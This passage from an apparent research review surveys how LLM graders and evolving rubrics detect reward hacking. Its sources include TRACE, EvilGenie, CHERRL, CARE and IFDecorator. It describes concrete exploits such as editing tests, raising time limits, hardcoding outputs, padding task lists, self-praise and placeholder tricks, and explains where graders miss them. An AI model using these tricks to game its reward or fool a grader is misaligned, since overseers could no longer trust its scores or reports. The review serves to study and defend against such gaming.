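Only the two alpha gains on SummEval met the standard. The graders became noticeably more consistent on the summaries. Editing other clauses barely changed alpha, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the graders' agreement with expert ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, didn't detectably change. The confidence interval for the change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small loss or gain is possible.

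The results on the other collections are less informative. On HealthBench, the procedure changed only five of the 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the test cases. Agreement with physicians fell by 0.023 in macro-F1, but this wasn't significant after Han and Kim corrected for the number of tests. On USR, the graders already agreed fairly well on several of the qualities, and the rise in alpha was too small to count as an improvement.

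Examples can't explain much of the gain on SummEval. Across the three collections, only 12 of the 23 chosen clauses received example pairs, compared with 16 of the 23 control clauses. If attaching clear examples to any clause made graders more consistent, the control should have done well. Examples might still help on contested clauses, but the experiment can't show this because it combined them with rewriting. Testing the rewritten wording without examples would have separated the two effects.

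The examples also had two weaknesses. First, they were all items on which the graders were unanimous, so they came from the easy ends of the range. Greenbank and Doran made the same complaint about HMRC's draft. Second, the verdicts were the graders' own. Such examples can remind graders of what they already agree on, but they can't correct a mistake that all five share.

The rewriting has a similar problem, because when a clause has two readings, an editor who doesn't know which one the experts used may choose the wrong one, and all five graders will then follow it. This may have happened here, since on all three collections the graders agreed with people slightly less after edits to contested clauses than after edits to the control clauses. The gap was largest on SummEval, at 0.022, though its confidence interval just reached zero. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear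 clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clauses should mean.

Han and Kim also had the editor rewrite whole rubrics without any information about disagreements. This changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every collection, whereas Sharma and colleagues found heavy losses. The most likely explanation is that Han and Kim told the editor not to introduce anything new to assess, while Sharma and colleagues asked for additions, though the models and tasks also differed.

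One mistake in the preliminary checks could recur with any clause that forbids something. A HealthBench criterion fails responses that ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting of such questions should fail, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the response, without giving an explanation. An anti-exploit clause also forbids something, so its examples should probably show both the correct verdict and how to record it.

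### Agreement that people don't share

Mukherjee and colleagues found the same gap between consistency and accuracy without editing any rubrics. They compared five graders with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. When scoring whether the language was acceptable, the graders agreed with each other about as much as the human raters did, with average correlations of 0.356 and 0.357, but the correlation between graders and humans was only 0.207.

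The gap was smaller for rubric requirements that a grader could verify, where the correlation was 0.418 between graders and people and 0.474 among the people. A grader could also verify some exploits, such as a program that returns stored answers to the visible tests. Judging whether a cache is ordinary engineering or an abuse of the benchmark is more like answering the subjective questions, and agreement between graders would be poor evidence that they had judged correctly.

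Human labels can also improve a grader without appearing in its prompt. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used 200 human-scored cases to correct a grader's scores afterwards. For essays that GPT-4o-mini scored directly from the rubric, the correction raised agreement with people from 0.458 to 0.541 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that allows for chance agreement and penalises large differences most. The full method, which also turns the rubric into a fixed checklist and requires evidence from the text for each decision, reached 0.708.

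Correcting only the final scores can make a lenient grader stricter, but it can't separate two cases that the grader scored the same. To separate them, the grader needs to recognise the feature that makes them different, which a contrast pair is meant to teach.

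## Graders that look for exploits in coding work

Most tests of graders on work meant to fool them come from programming, where people can often check whether a program works by running it. The grader usually reads a trajectory (the full record of what a model wrote, the commands it ran and their output) and decides whether it contains an exploit.

### Judged alone or in a group

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built TRACE, a test set of 517 trajectories. Of these, 249 are benign and 268 contain one or more of 54 kinds of exploit, from weakening a test to padding code with comments. Claude Opus 4.5 generated every trajectory, including the user's messages. They instructed it to write exploits that emerge gradually, as well as honest work on related tasks. Three software engineers then checked the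 trajectories for realism and for the presence and kind of exploit, and accepted about 81%.

The grader judges trajectories either one at a time or in groups of five or ten, with a separate verdict on each trajectory. The best grader, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when judging them one at a time and 63% when judging them in groups.

These percentages are macro-F1 scores, which also count the benign cases, so they aren't the share of exploits caught. On the full set, a grader that never raised a false alarm would score 45% if it caught one exploit in eight and 63% if it caught about 35% of them. When it judged alone, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the exploits. It also gained the most from groups of ten, about 34 points.

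Deshpande and colleagues also varied the share of benign trajectories in the group from 25% to 90%. As the share rose, every model's descriptions of the exploits it detected matched their labelled kinds more often. This could be a problem in training, because once a model has learned an exploit, most of its attempts at a task may use it, leaving the grader few honest attempts for comparison.

The other trajectories in a group came without verdicts or reasons, so the grader had to infer which ones were honest. TRACE therefore supports worked examples only indirectly. It suggests that comparison helps, and a labelled honest case should be at least as useful for comparison as an unlabelled one, but TRACE did not test labelled cases.

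The gain from grouping may also be smaller than it looks. The published instructions tell the grader to compare several trajectories and find the outliers. If graders that saw only one trajectory at a time got the same instructions, they had nothing to compare it with, which could have lowered their scores.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) adds to this doubt. It tested six cheaper models on 5,021 cases from six public collections, one case at a time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged 82.5% of cases correctly on TRACE and MALT combined. MALT is a collection of agent runs from the research organisation METR. Even if the model made no mistakes on MALT, it must have judged about 68% of TRACE correctly, which implies a macro-F1 of at least 63%. So a cheap model judging cases one at a time, with different instructions, did about as well on TRACE as the best grader did when judging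 cases in groups. The models and the way the transcripts were presented also differed, so the instructions may not fully explain the result.

### Form and meaning

A grader can detect some exploits from the record of the work alone, such as when a model deletes a failing test. To detect others, it has to understand what the user wanted, because a program can satisfy every line of its specification and still fail to serve its purpose.

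Deshpande and colleagues found match rates of roughly 0.6 to 0.95 for exploits of form, such as changing tests or tailoring a program to them. The rates were between 0 and 0.4 for exploits of meaning, such as embellishing the code's style or taking hints from information around the task, though people did well on both kinds.

The grader's instructions may explain part of this gap. They defined reward hacking as exploiting the evaluation instead of solving the problem, and gave four examples: changing tests, hardcoding outputs, manipulating the environment and exploiting loopholes in how success is measured. The first two are among the kinds that graders identified best. The labels are also less certain for the kinds that graders identified worst, because the human reviewers rejected more trajectories in subjective categories.

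*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports a similar gap with a different likely cause. Three people labelled each of 200 runs by coding agents, and language models' labels closely matched theirs on whether an agent had read certain files or interfered with its environment. The models were worse at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, probably because that required tracking all its actions through a long log.

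Consistency was again a poor guide to accuracy. The three best graders on TRACE gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time, although all of them missed many exploits. Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the graders' explanations and found some recurring mistakes:

- When the user in the trajectory accepted the work without noticing the exploit, the grader often took that as proof that nothing was wrong.
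- When the model being graded was open about a shortcut, the grader tended to excuse it.
- Graders often dismissed bad code that merely satisfied the checks as ordinary poor engineering.

More direct instructions didn't remove the last habit. Successful graders often compared a submission with what a legitimate solution would have looked like, much as the Advisory Panel compares a tax scheme with the ordinary transaction that would have had the same result. A worked example could supply that comparison.

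### False alarms and borderline work

A grader may catch more exploits only because it flags more cases overall. In Quan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 2.2% of clean cases and, judging by its overall accuracy, missed about 11% of exploits. GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3% of clean cases and still missed about 15% of exploits. The four strongest graders' catch rates were 25 to 28 percentage points lower on TRACE and MALT, which consist of long runs with tools, than on the other collections.

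When exploits are rare, even a grader with a low false-alarm rate can flag more honest runs than exploits. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, cite METR's finding of 18 exploits in 789 GPT-5 runs, with a grader that missed 16.7% of exploits and flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, the grader would catch 15 exploits and raise about 35 false alarms, so roughly 70% of the runs it flagged would be honest.

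Gabor and colleagues' benchmark uses 154 hard programming-contest problems. The coding agent can see and edit most of the tests, and the grader's instructions describe five kinds of exploit and two borderline kinds of shortcut. Across 308 submissions from two agents, the GPT-5 grader missed two of the 12 known exploits and raised three false alarms. On the clearly specified problems, its only mistake was a false alarm about a legitimate program with an adjustable parameter. People reviewed only the submissions that an automated check had flagged, plus a few others, so they may have missed some exploits.

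The other mistakes were on nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected some valid answers. In two cases, the program calculated the right answer but hard-coded the number of decimal places that the tests expected for particular results. GPT-5 called this an exploit, while the human reviewers considered it harmless formatting. A one-line worked example could settle this, but someone would first have to decide which verdict it should give.

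Such choices can greatly change the results. GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions under a strict definition, but 25.3% when "heuristic" solutions also counted. Heuristic solutions are structured attempts that work for many inputs but don't solve the general problem. Gabor and colleagues call them misaligned but not reward hacking, since they may be the best a model can do.

Hidden tests, which the model can't see, also cause false alarms. Of 14 submissions that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, seven were exploits, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

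*ProgramBench* (2026) shows that graders can often disagree when the guidance doesn't settle a borderline question. In its tasks, a model must rebuild a program by watching how it behaves, without looking up the original source code. Nine graders, three from each of three model families, checked 786 runs against a rubric with two violations: looking up the source and submitting a thin wrapper around the original program. They disagreed on 16% to 57% of tasks, depending on which model did the work. Their overall agreement was 0.57 by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

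Much of the disagreement was about which reference material the model was allowed to read. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of other people's libraries, which happened to be stored on the machine. Five graders called this a violation, and four called it legitimate because the libraries weren't the program it had to rebuild. In another run, the model read public documentation for the program, which four graders called a violation and five called legitimate. Five votes decided the verdict, so changing a single vote would have reversed either result.

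Two worked examples would probably have made the graders much more consistent on these questions, though the benchmark's designers would first have had to decide what they wanted. They instead blocked internet access, which made most source lookups impossible but also prevented legitimate uses.

A grader can also score suspicion instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. *Incident-Arena* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1, on which a score of at least 0.3 covers questionable behaviour such as looking around for solution files, and 0.85 or more indicates a strategy for passing the checks without making the intended repair. A scale suits the directory listings that Thaman counted as borderline false alarms, but a developer who uses the score as a training reward still has to decide how much to deduct for a 0.3.

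### An exploit that the guidance doesn't name

No published experiment appears to compare a bare general clause, a list of named exploits and annotated worked examples on kinds of exploit that the guidance doesn't mention. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) comes closest. It compares a closed list with a general definition on an exploit that neither mentions.

The task is office work rather than coding. A model must reconcile four customer orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can game the score by taking unfinished orders off the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. The closed-list instructions define manipulation as only these two actions. The general version covers any action that raises the visible score without real progress, and gives the two actions as examples.

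Kezendirane first tested graders on 60 real runs by a small model. The runs included 14 attempts at the two known exploits and 35 honest failures. With the full log and a summary of what each action had changed, the graders did as follows:

| Grader | Guidance | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Closed list | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General definition | 4 | 0 |
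| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed list | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | General definition | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, no model | | 14 | 1 |

The general definition made the small grader much more lenient and helped Gemini slightly. Without the summary, Gemini did better with both versions, catching 10 exploits with the list and 11 with the definition, but the definition raised its false alarms from one to three. The numbers are small, and the two sets of instructions differed in other ways, such as the closed-list version requiring the grader to fill in a checklist before giving a score.

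The new exploit was to add orders that the task hadn't asked for. A model that has finished two of its four orders scores 50%. If it adds and completes two easy orders, its score rises to four out of six, or 67%, although it has made no more progress on the task. Kezendirane scripted five such runs and later another 25. Gemini flagged none of them under either set of instructions, even though most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders.

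That was the correct reading of the closed list, but under the general definition it was a failure to apply the clause. The phrase "real progress" probably caused the failure, because the model did complete the extra orders correctly. A worked example could explain that extra work is an exploit when its only effect on the score is to hide unfinished work. But an example about this exact trick would turn it into another named exploit. To learn whether examples help with unfamiliar exploits, researchers would have to explain the principle with a different trick and then test the grader on this one.

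The general definition also led Gemini to flag honest work. When it had only the log, it flagged seven of 25 runs in which a model had made two honest mistakes and marked everything complete. Those runs had a visible score of 100% for half the work. This gap between score and work was larger than in the padded runs, so Gemini may have reacted to its size rather than its cause.

With the log alone, the small grader gave far better verdicts, flagging all 25 padded runs and none of the 25 honest ones, but every explanation it gave for the padded runs was false. It wrote that the model had removed orders from the list, when the model had added them. The verdicts alone would have suggested that the grader could recognise a new kind of exploit. With the summary of changes added, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs.

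All the padded runs followed one script. Gemini ran with minimal thinking, so a stronger grader with more time might do better. A grader that catches none of the 25 cases could still have a true detection rate as high as 13%.

In contrast to a general clause, the two fixed rules in the table caught every known exploit and none of the padded runs. Thaman also detects exploits with fixed rules, and a manual check found three false alarms among 50 flagged runs and no misses among 50 others. Such rules need few resources and are accurate for known tricks, so a developer would do well to use them alongside a general clause.

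Some further evidence comes from training a grader on labelled cases instead of showing it examples in its instructions. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of their six collections and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. They measured AUROC, the chance that the grader gives a randomly chosen exploit a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean case, so guessing would score 0.5. AUROC improved on five of the six collections, and the average rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on *School of Reward Hacks* it fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

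Most of these tests didn't involve a new kind of exploit, because the collections overlap. The exception is a set of arithmetic puzzles in which models tampered with the code that checks their answers. Quan and colleagues put no other collection in that category. Training the grader without the puzzles still raised its AUROC on them from 0.969 to 0.999. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the grader was already close to perfect and the training data included TRACE, which contains the similar exploit of changing tests. The training labels were also only yes or no, so the result doesn't show whether including reasons would have helped.

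### A contrast pair about a time limit

Defining exploits by the act rather than the result can reduce arguments about a general clause. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) takes this approach because an act is easier to identify and researchers can set the definition in advance. The study's policy forbids a model from changing the tests, whatever the outcome.

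This works well if the ban is part of the model's instructions. As a general check for exploits, it would also flag some legitimate work, because correcting a faulty test can be harmless or even desirable, as Gabor and colleagues point out. Similarly, TRACE classifies extending a test's time limit as an exploit when the aim is to let slow code pass, but developers also change time limits for good reasons.

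The two contrasting examples below are invented to show how guidance for a grader could handle this. Their layout is based on HMRC's examples, which give the argument for the tax arrangement before the verdict.

A company runs a nightly job that matches payments to invoices. A test fails if the job takes more than 60 seconds on a sample file, and it now takes 90. The user asks a model to make the job fast enough to pass. The model can edit both the program and the test's settings.

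| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Adds an index, so that the program no longer searches every invoice for each payment | Raises the time limit to 120 seconds |
| Result | The job takes 20 seconds and passes | The job still takes 90 seconds and passes |
| Argument for credit | The job now meets the limit | The test passes, and nobody said the limit was fixed |
| Verdict | Full credit | No credit |
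| Reason | The test measures speed, and the job is faster | The user wanted a faster job, and only the measurement has changed |

The second verdict would change if, before the work began, the user had decided that 120 seconds was acceptable and told the model to update the limit, because the edit would then be part of the task. The model's opinion that 60 seconds is too strict wouldn't change the verdict, and neither would the user's thanks afterwards if the user believed that the job had become faster. The guidance should include the point about thanks, because graders on TRACE often treated a user's approval as proof of honest work.

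The reversed case matters as much as the first two. A grader that saw only those two could get both right by learning that any change to a time limit is an exploit, and would then flag a model that had done exactly what the user asked. The second and reversed cases contain the same edit, so the grader has to consider who set the limit and what the user wanted. These two cases also differ in only one fact, unlike HMRC's two offshore trust examples.

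The three cases leave many questions open, such as whether a cache is acceptable when a benchmark repeats its inputs. They don't settle this because the cache really does make the program faster, at least on the test.

### How to test worked examples directly

A direct experiment would give the same graders the same cases under several kinds of guidance:

1. a one-sentence general clause
2. the clause and a list of named exploits
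3. the clause and worked examples with verdicts but no reasons
4. the clause and the same examples with reasons
5. the clause and contrast pairs with reasons, including facts that would reverse a verdict
6. the clause and the same cases without verdicts or reasons, as in TRACE

The last version would show whether graders benefit from the annotations or just from having something to compare. Comparing the third and fourth versions would isolate the effect of reasons. The versions with examples should be about the same length, so that length couldn't explain the results.

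The researchers would divide the exploits into families and leave some families out of all the lists and examples. They would omit whole families rather than individual cases because a grader could recognise a familiar trick in a new program. They would test the graders on both the included and the omitted families, then swap the two groups and repeat the test. Someone would also have to check whether any omitted family closely resembles an included one, as changing a test resembles changing the code that runs it.

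Each exploit would need an honest look-alike, such as raising a time limit because the user asked for it. People who hadn't seen the guidance would label all the cases and mark any they disagreed on. The researchers would report misses and false alarms separately for each family, and read a sample of the explanations, since the small grader in Kezendirane's study gave false reasons for its correct verdicts. Worked examples would pass the test if they helped graders catch more exploits from the omitted families without flagging more of the look-alikes.

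Much of the material already exists. TRACE has labels for 54 kinds of exploit, and *School of Reward Hacks* has 973 tasks with both an exploit and an honest answer. Most of those pairs would need editing to serve as contrast pairs, because two separate answers to one task usually differ in many ways besides the exploit.

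## Rubrics revised as models find new exploits

A grader that scores a fixed set of work can make mistakes only on that set. In training, its mistakes also affect which cases it sees next, because any response it wrongly accepts becomes more common. The model's responses therefore shift towards the gaps in the rubric.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how such mistakes compound under a simplified training rule. Each step multiplies a response's probability by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Suppose an honest answer starts 100 times as likely as an exploit, but the exploit scores 0.1 higher and η is 0.5. Each step then raises the exploit's odds relative to the honest answer by about 5%, and the two are equally likely after about 92 steps. In a fixed set of responses, the same mistake would affect about one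 response in a hundred.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the shift in real training runs. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's newly credited criteria that all three members of their reference panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

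The mix of mistakes hardly changed throughout training, though. Across 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the graders credited a compound requirement that was only partly met in 36% of cases, credited something the response didn't state in 35%, and accepted a loose match in 29%. Drift here meant more of the same exploits rather than new ones, so guidance that addressed these mistakes at the start would probably have stayed relevant.

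A better grader doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out, so the rubric itself has to be changed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises a case from Mahmoud and colleagues in which a strong grader with the rubric preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts, while graders without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something. The model learned to include more, and its answers became more complete but less concise and less accurate.

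### A grader with a known flaw

In ordinary training runs, researchers can't observe true quality, so they rarely know when an exploit began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a test environment, CHERRL, in which the researchers deliberately add a flaw to the reward. Two copies of Qwen3.5-27B grade each response. One applies the rubric, and the other checks only for a particular habit and adds 0.5 to the reward if the habit is present. The model in training, Qwen3-4B, receives the total as its reward, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

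The experiments tested four habits: using certain words, adding blessings or other warm phrases, praising one's own response, and arranging the response in a fixed three-part format. Each was tested on general instructions (VerInstruct) and on medical questions (HealthBench), for eight runs in total. In six runs the model learned the exploit, and the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The model did not learn the warm tone on general instructions or the three-part format on medical questions, perhaps because it so rarely produced them there by chance.

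The researchers counted each exploit as starting at the first step where both the bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the habit passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploit had started. A ratio above 1 means the habit was more common in responses that did the task well.

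| Task and habit | Odds ratio | Exploit began at step | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Medical, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| General, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| General, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| General, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

Within each task, the model found a habit sooner if that habit tended to accompany good work. Training probably reinforced the habit along with the good work, so it was already common when the model began to exploit it. Three exploits per task are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. The pattern also suggests that the earliest exploits will be hard to tell from good work by their form.

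Once an exploit had started, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the three-part format, which Qwen3-4B produced in only 66% of trials even when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other habits.

The exploits also lowered scores on some benchmarks. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on a reward without a flaw, and 36.1 after training on one with a bonus for self-praise. Training on general instructions with the self-praise bonus lowered the score on an instruction-following benchmark from 31.7 to 23.7. But the same model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, went from 10.3 to 10.5, so a developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have missed the decline.

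The detector in the last column is a language model agent that examines the training log afterwards. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, proposes what the exploit might be, writes code to count it, and narrows down when it began. With Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the three-part format, which spread so gradually that its measured start ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on which of the 12 pairs of thresholds was used.

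Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by about 46 steps on average when it used Claude Opus. A simpler monitor, which judged a few responses from one step at a time, missed three of the six exploits entirely. As in TRACE, comparing pieces of work made exploits easier to see. Because all six runs contained an exploit, the test can't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

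### Bans written after early runs

Once developers have found an exploit, they can write a rule against it. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe doing this in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, where they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on creative writing, emotional conversations and similar tasks. In their first runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They collected the responses with abnormally high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into categories and wrote a "Reward Hacking Defense Rubric", which they applied in all later stages of training.

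The published version bans opening with praise for the user's question and praising one's own response. A response that does either gets a score of zero, however good the rest is. The rubric includes short examples, some in contrasting pairs. "This is a great question" counts as opening praise, but a sentence calling artificial intelligence an interesting field doesn't. The rubric's stated reason is that the praise isn't aimed at the question. The rubric labels examples that contain the banned praise "PASS" and harmless ones "FAIL", which could easily confuse a grader.

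Huang and colleagues report that the rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer. They don't publish a comparison of the same training with and without the rubric. The trained model gained 5.2 points on average across seven benchmarks, but that figure reflects the whole system, including thousands of other rubrics and a two-stage training schedule.

Early runs can also miss exploits that take longer to appear. In CHERRL, a trial run of 300 steps would have revealed only three of the six exploits, missing both cases of self-praise. But Huang and colleagues found self-praise early, so the timing evidently depends on the model, the grader and the tasks.

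Developers can also look for gaps before training begins. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes responses designed to satisfy the current rubric, then turns any defects it finds in them into new criteria. *RubricArmor* likewise describes repairing a rubric in advance, and presents this as a complement to measures taken during training.

### Criteria that change at every step

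Other developers revise the rubric continuously. In an early version of this idea, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) had a second model monitor training and keep rewriting the grader's instructions. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations.

In their method, GPT-4.1 can revise the rubric at every training step, even when no one suspects an exploit. It reads the question, the current criteria and all the responses the model being trained has just produced, then writes up to five new criteria. Some reward strengths the rubric had overlooked, and others penalise faults such as copying text from sources to make the citations look accurate. GPT-4.1-mini grades the responses.

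To see how this works on an exploit, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper on a technique called RAG. Some responses unexpectedly contained Python code. GPT-4.1 added a criterion against irrelevant code, and responses with such code became less common than in a run with a fixed rubric. The demonstration is clear, but it involves only one request and a fault that is easy to spot.

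They also ran the full training without the evolving criteria, which lowered average scores on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training went on. This comparison removed all the new criteria at once, including many that added facts the model had found in its searches, so it doesn't show how much the penalties for exploits contributed.

The system also discards criteria, because the list would otherwise keep growing. It removes any new criterion on which all the current responses score the same, then keeps the remaining ones that separate the responses most. This makes sense for measuring quality but is risky for preventing exploits. If a ban on irrelevant code works perfectly, every response scores the same on that criterion, and the system deletes it. The model could then start adding irrelevant code again, and GPT-4.1 would have to detect it again. Shao and colleagues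 don't report whether this happened.

### Repairs based on an honest answer

Li and colleagues' method, CARE, keeps an example of good work for every task. Before training, GPT-4.1 answered about 10,000 prompts, and two other models checked the answers. The researchers kept 9,000 that both models accepted, and people later approved 199 of 200 sampled answers.

During training, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares the highest-scoring response to each prompt with this reference answer. If the response seems to have met a criterion by a trick, Qwen rewrites the criterion or adds a ban, and any later response that breaks the ban gets zero. Otherwise, Qwen looks for a real difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a stricter criterion.

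In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the response be a script. The model in training returned Python code. Because the reference answer was a broadcast script, the reviewing model identified the exploit and added a requirement that the response be a sports broadcast script, not a program.

Li and colleagues tested parts of the method separately on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. InfoBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions:

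| Training | InfoBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 81.2 | 2.0 |
| Fixed rubric and two general anti-exploit criteria | 82.0 | 2.4 |
| Repairs only | 82.9 | 5.3 |
| Repairs only, without reference answers | 77.4 | 4.4 |
| Repairs only, with bans averaged in instead of giving zero | 80.8 | 3.4 |
| Stricter criteria only | 81.1 | 9.3 |
| Repairs and stricter criteria | 83.9 | 10.7 |

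This comparison separates repairs from other improvements, unlike the one in DR Tulu. Repairs alone added 1.7 points on InfoBench and 3.3 on Arena-Hard. Most of the full method's gain on Arena-Hard came from the stricter criteria, which raise standards rather than close loopholes.

Repairs without reference answers did more harm than good on InfoBench. Li and colleagues' audit suggests this was because the reviewing model, with no reference answer for comparison, banned a good deal of legitimate work. Two stronger models both agreed with 95.2% of its decisions about exploits when it had seen a reference answer, but with only 65.3% when it hadn't. People who checked 200 cases agreed at similar rates, 99.1% and 67.1%.

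The second row of the table comes closest to testing a general clause in training. Li and colleagues periodically compared the model's answers with GPT-4.1's and recorded the share of comparisons in which a grader preferred the model's. With the fixed rubric, that share peaked around step 100 and then fell. With the two general criteria added, it began to fall only after about step 220. Under the full method, it was still rising at step 300, and three repeat runs each ended at 45%.

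The general criteria therefore seem to have delayed the decline without preventing it. But this was one run with a small model, and the criteria had no worked examples. A general clause with good examples might have lasted longer.

### Trip wires outside the reward

After any of these revisions, developers need to know whether the model has stopped exploiting the rubric or found another way to do it. They can't judge this from the reward, because a successful exploit raises it. For this check, *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate test instructions called trip wires.

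Suppose an instruction requires a blog title in double angle brackets, with the format given as "<<title>>". If a program checks only for the brackets, a model can pass by returning "<<title>>" without writing a title. Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that invite tricks like this, and rules that detect four kinds: copied placeholders, lists with dummy entries, pointless repetition to reach a required length, and section markers with nothing behind them. Their "hack rate" is the share of these instructions on which the model uses at least one of the tricks.

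The trip wires never affect the reward, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid them. When Guo and colleagues rewarded a model using only programmed checks, its hack rate peaked at 66%. They then added a grader that ignores the detailed constraints and judges only whether the response does what the user wanted. They report that this reduced the hack rate from 14.5% to 7.6%.

That grader applies something like a general clause, and the reward didn't list the four tricks. The improvement is therefore better evidence of a general effect than a drop in a trick the rubric had banned by name would be. A model trained without this grader scored 90.0% on IFEval, a public test of instruction following, but still had a high hack rate, so good benchmark results didn't rule out exploits.

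Trip wires detect only the tricks they were built for, so a model that switched from these four tricks to a fifth would appear to improve. Once the trip wires have caught something, developers may also be tempted to copy them into the rubric. After that, a low hack rate might mean only that the model had learned to avoid those four tricks.

### The costs of revision

Changing the rubric during training changes what the reward measures. Li and colleagues' training reward dipped around steps 100 and 200. They attribute this partly to the revised rubrics, because the model goes through all the prompts in about 94 steps and is then trained on them again with stricter criteria. Its win rate against fresh answers from Qwen3-8B, which played no part in the training, still rose from 30% at step 100 to 52% at step 200 and 69% at step 300. Someone who saw only the reward might have concluded that the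 model was getting worse.

The simplest solution is to keep one measure fixed. *Rubric Dropout* uses a stronger grader from another model family to rescore the same responses every 20 steps, and tracks how many criteria the training grader accepts and the stronger one rejects. Developers could also keep a set of old responses and grade them with each new version of the rubric, which would separate changes in the rubric from changes in the model. HMRC has largely avoided this problem by rarely revising its examples, but some of them are out of date as a result.

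Added criteria also accumulate, and Li and colleagues argue that a growing list makes graders less accurate and creates contradictions, but their evidence is indirect. A rival method that adds criteria without rewriting old ones scored 79.0 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 for a fixed rubric, though it did better on some other measures and differed from CARE in several ways. The version of CARE that only made criteria stricter began to decline after about step 200, and Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether the new criteria or the original ones caused the decline.

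Huang and colleagues found more direct evidence that rubrics can conflict. When they trained only on creativity and empathy, scores on two instruction-following tests fell by about 6 points. When they trained only on following instructions, scores on a test of emotional intelligence fell by 2.2 points. These rubrics were for different kinds of task, however, and no study here measures conflicts between worked examples under one clause. A new example could also change unrelated verdicts, since graders that apply several criteria at once often change their verdict on one criterion when the others change.

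The concern that a fix teaches a model to avoid only the listed form still rests mostly on argument. For example, Huang and colleagues' rubric bans praise for the user's question, but as written it wouldn't cover a model that opened by praising the user's knowledge instead. Neither they nor Li and colleagues report testing whether models switched from a banned trick to a similar one. Researchers could use CHERRL to test this by keeping the bonus for all self-praise, banning one form of it and checking whether the other forms became more common.

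Revision takes computing time and can introduce mistakes. CARE lengthened each training step by 41%, from 318 seconds to 449. A mistaken ban that gives a response zero does more damage than a mistaken criterion that deducts a few points. Li and colleagues suggest revising only from time to time, or only where an exploit seems likely. That would save time and leave fewer versions of the rubric to compare, but a new exploit could spread for longer before anyone corrected it.
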